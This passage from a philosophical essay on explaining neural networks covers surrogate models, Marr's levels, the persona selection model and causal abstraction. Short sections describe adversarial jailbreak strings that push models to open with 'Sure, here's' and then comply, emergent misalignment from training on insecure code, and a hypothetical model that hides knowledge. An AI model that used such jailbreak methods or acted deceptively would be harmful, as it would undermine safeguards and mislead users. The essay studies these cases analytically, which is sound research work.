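
Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this idea to defend surrogate models against critics such as Rudin. Rudin argues that a surrogate has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

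Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe the reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the race term may have compensated for the linear model's poor fit. Surrogates aim at what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree.

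Fleisher grants that surrogates compute a different function from the original network and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that they can still provide substantial understanding, since the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps us understand gases. His main example is LIME, a method that makes small changes to an input, observes how the network's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula is simple enough to grasp, marks some features as unimportant by giving them a weight of zero, and leaves out the effects of large changes that the user is unlikely to make.

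Fleisher is right that being false in some cases doesn't disqualify an explanation. If it did, circuits would be disqualified too, because a circuit leaves out every component whose effect the researcher considers small. But physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and that it works at low pressure and high temperature because adding terms for the interactions between molecules hardly changes the answer there. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where a typical surrogate fails and why it works elsewhere.

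Sullivan therefore asks for tests that distinguish a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. For example, a Dutch health institute simplified a pollution model by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, which unfairly shifted blame to farms. One of Sullivan's tests is whether a surrogate gives the same output as the original on every input. In one comparison, the best method reached only about 85% agreement. Another test is to remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and see whether the original's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this, but noted that researchers had hidden a classifier's most important feature from LIME and from SHAP, a similar method.

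We could try the removal test on our example. Suppose the surrogate gives weight only to "kill". We keep that word and change the others. If the model answers "How do I kill time at an airport?", the other words mattered.

Fleisher points out that scientists also rely on imperfect models of bat evolution and the climate, and judge them by how well they predict. But anyone with access to a network can rerun it in seconds with one thing changed, which nobody can do with bat evolution, so there is less excuse for trusting an untested surrogate. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter, and that many current uses may not be well supported.

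### Scoring explanations by their virtues

Choosing between explanations is a problem for mechanistic work too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two teams seemed to have valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. They collect properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, drawing on Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Hempel. For an explanation E and observations x1 to xn, the main ones include:

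- accuracy: P(x1, …, xn | E), the probability of the observations if E is true
- co-explanation: log[P(x1, …, xn | E) / (P(x1 | E) × … × P(xn | E))], which measures how far E connects the observations
- fruitfulness: the probability that E gives to data nobody had when they proposed it
- simplicity: the number of things E mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it
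- being hard to vary: no small edit to E would increase log(accuracy) minus complexity
- lawfulness: E appeals to general principles about networks

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model refuses two borderline requests. One explanation is that a single mechanism, with a 50% chance of being active in this model, produces both refusals. Another is that each request has its own mechanism, each with an independent 50% chance of being active. Both explanations give each refusal a probability of 1/2, but the first gives the pair a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4. The first therefore scores log 2 for co-explanation, and the second scores zero.

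The definition of "hard to vary" seems too weak. An explanation meets it even if every small edit makes the explanation only slightly worse, so the explanation could still be easy to adjust when results conflict with it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods, including clustering and compact proofs. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy.

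| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | makes testable predictions | gives no causal steps and may cope badly with outliers |
| Sparse autoencoders | make testable predictions and use one dictionary for many inputs | some features may barely affect the output, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary |
| Circuits | make accurate, testable predictions about interventions | seldom connect different tasks or appeal to general principles |
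| Compact proofs | reward both accuracy and simplicity, and generally need a mechanism | nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models |

These verdicts are about methods, so deciding which of the two teams was right would require scoring the explanations themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity among the most important virtues, but say the field still has no suitable way to measure it.

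### Explaining by laws of learning

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that cataloguing a model's features may be like naming beetles without learning how they evolved. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that general principles are now emerging, and calls the future theory "learning mechanics". It cites simplified networks that people can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing theory of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

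One of the laws is that, within a family of architectures, error on new data falls as a power of the computing power, the amount of data and the size of the network. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents. Another concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss at the network's current weights. When each training step uses all the data and has step size η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. A loss of ½λw², with a single weight w and curvature λ, shows where this number comes from. Each step replaces w with

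w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so w overshoots zero by more with each step. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

This is close to what Hempel wanted from an explanation, because it derives a regularity from more general principles. Simon and colleagues find few such derivations in mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. They say the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The field also depends on assumptions that a theory of learning might justify or correct: that features are directions, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler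 ones.

They also accept that learning mechanics on its own would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Its laws mostly describe averages over many weights and inputs, so both of the laws above could hold for a model that refuses to discuss killing Python processes and for one that doesn't.

### Do the theories conflict?

Some of the disagreement disappears when people state their questions in full, because different questions call for different information. A counterfactual can be a good answer for a user who wants to reword a request, a circuit for a developer who wants to know how "kill" led to "Sorry", and a scaling law for a theorist who wants to know why error falls with size.

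Theories of explanation conflict when the same answer to the same question counts as an explanation under one theory but not another. Suppose a surrogate predicts refusals from the word "please", because polite users happened to ask riskier questions. Did the model refuse because the user was polite? Under Hempel's conditions, we can say yes if the correlation is strong and counts as a law. Anyone who thinks explanations must cite causes will say no if deleting "please" doesn't change whether the model refuses.

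Kitcher also held that our causal judgements derive from our efforts to unify what we know, whereas the mechanists start with causes. Experiments on networks favour the mechanists on this point, since we can find out how deleting a word from a prompt affects a model's refusals without having a unified theory of refusals.

Weber, De Vreese and Van Bouwel, in *How to Study Scientific Explanation?*, argue that Hempel, Kitcher and Salmon each defined a type of explanation well, but gave no arguments for their claims about how scientists do or should explain things. If that is right, we can use each theory where it suits the question. The surrogate based on "please" may be enough to forecast how many requests the model will refuse next week, but it would mislead a user who deleted the word in the hope of getting an answer.

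## Whether a high-level explanation needs the mechanism beneath it

People usually explain each other's actions without mentioning neurons, as in "she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain". Explanations of language models often have the same form, such as "the model refused because it took the request to be harmful". Unlike a surrogate, this explanation is about something inside the model, but it mentions no heads, layers or activations. Philosophers of psychology have argued for decades about whether such explanations are complete or are placeholders for a description of the mechanism.

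### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can study any information-processing device, such as a cash register, at three levels.

- At the computational level, we describe what the device computes and why. The register adds. Addition suits a shop because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items, or on whether the customer pays for them in one pile or two.
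- At the algorithmic level, we describe how the device represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry.
- At the implementation level, we describe the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as a cash register, and two cash registers with identical chips may follow different steps. Researchers often treat a neural network's weights and activations as the implementation and look for the algorithm they carry out. The theory of causal abstraction defines that relation precisely, but it leaves open whether someone who knows only the algorithm is missing part of the explanation.

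### Pegs, money and gases

In *Philosophy and our mental life*, Hilary Putnam argued that the real concern behind the old question of whether we are matter or "soul-stuff" is the autonomy of our mental life. His best-known example is a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner and both the peg and the board are rigid. With unlimited computing power, a physicist could deduce the same result from the positions and velocities of all the particles, but Putnam thought the geometrical explanation was better because it leaves out irrelevant details and works equally well for wood and steel.

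In 1974 Jerry Fodor made a related argument about whole sciences. Coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common, so nobody could restate a law about money as a law of physics. Fodor held that psychological states are also multiply realisable, meaning that many different physical states can amount to the same psychological state. Two language models with different architectures might both represent a request as harmful, even if their activations had nothing obvious in common.

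Multiple realisability doesn't by itself entitle us to ignore the details. Many mixtures of LDL and HDL cholesterol add up to the same total, for example, but LDL contributes to heart disease and HDL doesn't, so patients with the same total can face different risks. James Woodward, whose account of causation many mechanists use, proposes a stricter condition in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be what we want to explain, L a large set of low-level variables and U a much smaller set of high-level ones. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if:

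1. some intervention on L changes E;
2. some intervention on U changes E;
3. for every value u of U, and any two low-level states l and l′ compatible with u, E(u, l) = E(u, l′).

Here E(u, l) is the value of E after interventions set U to u and L to l. In the distance network, let E be the output y, L the two inputs and U the signed difference x1 − x2. The inputs (3, 1), (5, 3) and (9, 7) all have a difference of 2 and give an output of 2. Once we know the difference, knowing the inputs adds no information about the output.

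Whether the condition holds depends on what we want to explain. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of a gas, which takes six numbers per molecule to describe fully. Once we know the temperature and volume, those numbers make almost no further difference to the pressure. But explaining the specific heat of a gas does require some molecular detail, because specific heat depends on quantum mechanics. Woodward also claims less than Putnam. He argues that conditional irrelevance makes it legitimate to explain something by high-level variables, without loss, but he doesn't think such an explanation is better than a low-level one would be if we could produce it.

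### Did the model refuse because it took the request to be harmful?

To apply the third condition to this claim, let U be a yes-or-no variable for whether the model takes the request to be harmful, L its activations and E whether it refuses. All the activation patterns in which the model takes a request to be harmful must then lead to the same result. It shouldn't matter whether the request is about poison or a Python process, or whether the user wrote in English or Korean. An experimenter could test this by holding U at "yes", patching in other details from a different request and checking that the model still refuses.

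This test requires a way to measure U other than checking for a refusal. If "took the request to be harmful" just meant "refused", the third condition would hold automatically and the claim would explain nothing. Woodward likewise insists that a cause and its effect be distinct variables. What would make an internal state a representation of harm is a separate question.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. These strings are a hard case for the explanation. If such a string stops the model from taking the request to be harmful, U is "no" and the explanation survives. But if the model still takes the request to be harmful and complies anyway, the third condition fails. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests how this could happen. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that would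 make a reply open with words like "Sure, here's", and once a reply has begun that way, the most likely continuation is to comply. On this account, the model doesn't have to reassess the request in order to comply.

Woodward allows weaker versions of his condition, which require the details to be irrelevant only in most cases or only in the cases likely to occur. The explanation "It took the request to be harmful" may meet such a standard for requests people ordinarily write but fail for strings an attacker found by searching.

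### Explanations or sketches?

Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities, a method called functional analysis. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that these analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations once someone fills in the missing structure. One of their worries is that people can divide a capacity in many ways. For example, a system could keep its beliefs and desires in two separate stores, or in one store with a tag on each item. If the simpler capacities don't correspond to real components, nothing seems to distinguish the correct division from an arbitrary one.

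Accurate prediction alone can't settle whether a high-level explanation needs the mechanism beneath it. When Piccinini announced his argument in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, one reader objected that some analyses predict too well for their success to be an accident. The reader cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and put its accuracy at about 90%. But a surrogate based on the word "please" might also predict 90% of a model's refusals.

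Daniel Weiskopf argues in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* that not all psychological models describe mechanisms. A description of a mechanism typically gives the location and shape of its parts, while a psychological model may specify only how its elements affect one another. Similarly, we can understand how a central bank influences an economy without asking where the market is located. Piccinini and Craver allow a component to be too spread out to describe neatly, but Weiskopf objects that almost any complex system would then count as a mechanism.

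Weiskopf also distinguishes two ways to improve a model. One is to fill its gaps in the same vocabulary, for instance by specifying what information a memory store holds and in what format. The other is to explain how neurons implement the store. He argues that explaining the implementation answers a new question, and that an explanation can be complete without it. Someone who explains a broken window by citing the stone doesn't have to trace the causes back to the Big Bang. If every unexplained part made an explanation a sketch, most explanations in neuroscience would be sketches too.

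Weiskopf uses experiments on working memory as evidence that psychological models can describe real causes. According to one model, people hold words in mind by silently rehearsing their sounds. Similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map, cab, can", are harder to remember in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity of meaning has no such effect. Repeating an irrelevant word while reading a list should stop people from converting the written words into sounds, and it removes the disadvantage for similar-sounding words. The experimenters manipulated parts of the model separately, without identifying any neurons.

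Weiskopf accepts that evidence for a psychological model can come from anywhere, including the brain, so he and his opponents could agree on which experiments to run on a language model. They could still disagree about whether an account in terms of beliefs that passed them all would be incomplete. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that resolving the dispute may require deciding whether what counts as a task depends on the mechanism that performs it.

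### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that would behave intelligently by the wrong process. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the user replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints a fourth, and so on.

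The machine is built so that it can respond sensibly to anything a user types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it isn't intelligent.

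If Block is right, we can't confirm a high-level explanation by behaviour alone, but his argument gives no reason to describe every weight. He imagines Martians who behave like us but think by quite different processes, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of processing as unintelligent, the lookup table, but doesn't say intelligence requires any particular kind. His distinction belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, because a lookup table is unintelligent whether it is built from wheels or transistors.

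No language model could be a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model could still look up some answers and compute others. Suppose one network has memorised the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, while another adds digit by digit and carries. Even testing them on all 8,100 sums wouldn't distinguish them, and "it can add" would correctly predict the answers of both. But the first network has no stored answers for three-digit numbers, so the same explanation would predict only the second network's answers to those sums.

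### Beliefs, goals and personas

Daniel Dennett treated talk of beliefs and goals as a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. We can often predict a chess computer's move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the position and will do something sensible. Dennett held that if this method works reliably and widely for a system, then the system really has beliefs, whatever its internal design. In the Python case, we might assume that the model wants to avoid helping with violence and believes that the user intends some. We would then predict that it will answer once the user explains that a process is a running program. If it still refuses, we attributed the wrong belief or goal, or the method doesn't work here. The method would also work on Block's machine for an hour, which is a problem for Dennett if Block is right about the machine.

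In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is true. He considers "thought logging" a central challenge, which means building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A log for the Python request might include the belief that the user wants to hurt someone. We could test that entry more severely than Dennett's method requires. If the entry is correct, the belief should also influence the model's later answers, and an intervention that removes the belief should prevent the refusal.

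Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain an AI assistant's behavior by the character it plays. In their persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the language model to answer x with y should make the Assistant more like a character who would answer that way. A model trained to refuse the Python question might therefore become timid about other questions and refuse to explain how to kill weeds.

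This explains some surprising results. Researchers found that training a model to put security flaws in code led it to express desires to harm people. When they changed the prompts to request insecure code explicitly, training on the same code no longer had this effect. A person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes bad code because they were asked to. Most of these experiments came before the explanation was stated in 2026, so they support it less than successful predictions would. However, other researchers had proposed the general idea as early as 2022.

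Marks and colleagues also rely on evidence from inside models. In GPT-4o, for example, researchers found a feature that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased the misaligned behaviour that followed narrow training, and weakening the feature reduced it. Marks and colleagues attribute some unhumanlike mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the underlying model's failure to portray the Assistant well. That may be right, but if any odd behaviour can count as bad acting, the persona explanation risks becoming hard to refute. We would need a separate account of the model's limitations to know when to expect such failures.

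Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant may not fully explain the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words, not replying as the Assistant. In one case heads meant the liked task, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it generally favoured the result Claude would prefer, while the version without assistant training gave each side about 50%. The underlying model might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have affected how it portrayed the user. The coin tosses alone can't show which explanation is right.

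Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the same training could produce either of two mechanisms. A model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying.

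A user could distinguish the two mechanisms by asking about the 2024 Olympics and a 2022 election in the same message. Alice, who is lying, could still answer the second part, but Bob couldn't, assuming that the model simulates him for the whole reply. Training the model's characters to be more honest might also stop Alice from lying, but it probably wouldn't change Bob's answer, because he isn't lying. A description of the past behaviour, "it denies knowing about the Olympics", is true in both cases and doesn't predict either difference.

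### Studying AI systems from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should start with a model's large-scale properties and stop building up explanations from neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't track every molecule and that few psychologists try to measure what each neuron contributes to a thought. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a large network has a description short enough for a person to understand. They add that a shorter explanation would leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

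Hendrycks and Hiscott think past research supports their preference for representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses those patterns. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, and take this to show that a model's organisation matters more than its individual components.

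The comparison with meteorology holds only if low-level details matter little once the high-level quantities are known. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because averages such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about them that affects the weather. The fact that some layers can be removed without much effect suggests that some details of a network are similarly unimportant for ordinary inputs. But Zou's adversarial strings show that other details can decide whether a model refuses. The same concern about rare cases applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than most circuits do.

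Williams and colleagues, mostly philosophers, argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, because looking for mechanisms doesn't commit them to explaining networks at the lowest level. A pattern spread across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism if it has the right causes and effects. They answer the objection in principle, but not the complaint about the field's results.

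Some mechanistic researchers also work from the top down. In "The persona selection model," Olah, who coined the field's name, and his co-authors argue that auditors can look for familiar traits such as deception, using examples of deceptive people in the training text to find the relevant internal states. They acknowledge that current methods may find states learned from human text more easily than ones that arose later in training. An audit that starts from human traits could therefore miss a mechanism like the switch from Alice to Bob, in which the model misleads the user even though none of its characters is deceptive.

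## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network runs an algorithm

Two processes can give the same answers on every input tested, as memorising sums and carrying digits do for two-digit addition. To find out which process a network uses, researchers can change something inside it and check whether its answer changes in the same way as the algorithm's does under the corresponding change. Causal abstraction defines "corresponding" precisely enough for this check to succeed or fail.

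The standard example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. They present two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons haven't shown that they can. An obvious method is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the results. A network that always answers correctly might use this method or a different one.

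### Two causal models of one task

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables V and a mechanism F_X for each variable X, which is a function that fixes the value of X from the values of other variables. If A1 to A4 are the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, the algorithm has three mechanisms:

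B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise

Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that it does the same task. Its first layer contains two copies of the distance network. Neurons h1 and h2 add up to a = |x1 − x2|, and h3 and h4 add up to b = |x3 − x4|. A second layer of four neurons and an output neuron then compute

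y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and the network answers "yes" when y is at most 0.

In either model, an intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. Fixing B1 at 0, for example, makes the algorithm treat the first pair as different whatever the objects are.

### Matching one experiment to another

Call the network L and the algorithm H. Let τ be a map that translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω a map that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

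τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables in a model. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation with a restriction on τ. Each variable X in the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, Π_X, and the groups don't overlap. A function π_X turns the values in the group into a value of X, so that

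τ(v) = the list of π_X(v_X), one for each X

where v_X is the part of v that belongs to Π_X. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such τ amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups and collapsing some of the groups' values. In the example, we ignore the second layer, merge h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and collapse each group's values into "same" or "different". B1 is 1 when h1 = h2, and B2 is 1 when h3 = h4.

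On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so a and b are 0, y is 0 and the network answers "yes". On (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs, so h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. We now run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0) again, but patch in these values of h1 and h2. Then a is 1 and b is still 0, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer changes to "no". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1, which also changes the answer to "no".

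If we always patch the two neurons of a pair together, a and b can only be 0 or 1, and four cases cover every possible patch:

| a | b | \|a − b\| − 0.99(a + b) | Network | B1, B2 | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

Patching only one neuron of a pair can make both positive, as it did in the distance network. If both are 1, they are equal, which ought to mean "same", but the rest of the network responds as if the difference were 2. This doesn't count against the algorithm, because the theory leaves π undefined for values that no input produces.

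### When two values can share a name

The match is perfect for objects coded as 0 or 1, but it fails for some other numbers. On (3, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ, by 3 and by 1, and the network correctly outputs "yes". Without the 0.99 term, it would output "no" whenever the two differences had different sizes. On (200, 0, 1, 0) the expression is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly outputs "no". The same error occurs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero.

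The algorithm can't represent this mistake, because it has the same name for a difference of 1 and a difference of 200. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement we violate here the "abstract invariance condition". It is close to Woodward's third condition, and requires values that share a name to have the same effects downstream. In their example, an analyst labels two insurance plans "cheap" and a third "expensive". The insurer approves 90% of claims on one cheap plan and 10% on the other, so "What happens if someone takes a cheap plan?" has no single answer. Xia and Bareinboim treat "cheap" as a probability distribution over the two plans, which are equally common in the example, so the answer becomes 50%. That is useful for forecasting, but a similar average here would hide the difference between an input the network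 handles and one it doesn't.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons, so constructive abstraction is too strict for most real networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore let researchers translate the network first. A translation re-describes the network in new variables without losing any information, as when we replace h1 and h2 with their sum and difference. Formally, it is a one-to-one map from the old values to the new ones. Their definition is relative to a class 𝒞 of permitted translations:

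H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if, for some t in 𝒞, H is a constructive abstraction of t(L)

Causal abstraction has been proposed as a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It improves on older accounts, which required only that a sequence of physical states mirror a sequence of computational ones, because it also requires the system to respond correctly to interventions.

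If 𝒞 allows every translation, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. Even a simple translation can be hard to accept. Suppose that in a circuit, D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Nothing in this circuit checks the second pair separately. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when D1 = D2, and it always shows whether the second pair matches. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn.

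The interventions are awkward, however. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair differed, we have to set D1 to 0 and also rewire D2 to give the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, since we can use the translation to control the circuit. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little. This seems a reasonable way to use "implements", but the claim that a network implements an algorithm is then not very informative until we know which translations were permitted.

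### Searching for the right rotation

Researchers usually permit only linear translations, and often only rotations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why a rotation can matter, using a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true):

h1 = cos 20° · x1 − sin 20° · x2

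h2 = sin 20° · x1 + cos 20° · x2

answer "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

Suppose we guess that h1 represents x1. If so, running the network on (0, 1) with h1 patched in from (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the patch only raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and their total, 1.54, is too small to change the answer. The guess fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we rotate the pair (h1, h2) back by 20°, the new coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Patching the first of these gives a total of 1.88, and the network answers "true". So the network does implement the obvious algorithm, though patching only individual neurons would have led us to conclude that it doesn't.

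In a larger network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of directions k. Start with k perpendicular directions of length one, as the columns of a matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
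3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations with h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base). This gives the k chosen coordinates their values from the source and leaves everything else as it was.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if its variable took the value it has on the source input.
5. Adjust R to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.

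Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these patches after which the two answers agree. It equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. In the original method, researchers have to try different values of k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns how many directions each variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task, representing each object by a random vector. The network answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. They then looked for the algorithm that checks each pair. In the first layer, a search over groups of neurons reached an interchange intervention accuracy of only 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron map closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The rotation itself reached 100%. These figures are the best of three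 attempts, measured on the inputs used to find the rotation. The match also depended on the algorithm. When they looked for a variable that stored the identity of the first object, accuracy never exceeded 55%, and guessing would give about 50%.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a network stores the variable being tested. In a second experiment, a language model called BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. But when Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched within the directions it had found for this variable, they found separate directions for the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The model was storing the two words and had not yet computed whether the first entails the second. The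 same check on the same-or-different network scored about 51%, so that network seems to store whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

Rotations have limits as well. If features are in superposition, no rotation will give each one a coordinate of its own.

### Algorithms that are slightly wrong

Exact matches are rare outside small networks, so researchers measure how close a match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general recipe. Choose a way to compare the translated result with the algorithm's result, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average:

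score = average over i of Sim(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the case in which Sim is 1 if the final answers agree and 0 otherwise. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that this measure uses only the algorithm's output, not the rest of its structure.

The choice of error statistic can matter as much as the match. Suppose we approximate addition by an algorithm that rounds each number down to a whole ten before adding. For 17 + 25 it adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the correct answer in whole tens is 40, because the true sum is 42. The algorithm is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise correct. If all last digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10 and the algorithm is right 55% of the time. Someone who needs a guarantee for every input should use the largest error.

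When a match is approximate, the score also doesn't settle which algorithm we should use to explain the network. For example, a network might check each pair and compare the results, but treat one particular pair of different objects as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits perfectly and is, strictly speaking, the one the network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons why we might still explain the network by the simpler algorithm, without the exception. If some larger system corrects the network's mistakes, the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. We also need the simpler algorithm to call the odd answer a mistake.

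Geiger, Harding and Icard's best reason is that simple algorithms tend to predict better. If a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair, we should expect the child to manage arrows too, but we couldn't predict anything about arrows from a perfect list of the child's past answers. They cite some evidence for this in language models. Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped them predict whether the model would cope with a changed version of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the changed version might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

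The simple algorithm isn't always the better explanation, though. The hand-built network fails when one difference is more than 199 times the other, and an explanation that includes this exception is exact and predicts new answers better. An exception is worth including if it follows a rule, or if a single failure would have serious consequences.

### How a language model adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to a much larger network, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Asked "What month is six months after August?", the model usually answers correctly. The study found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so one might have guessed that the model moves six steps around the circle instead.

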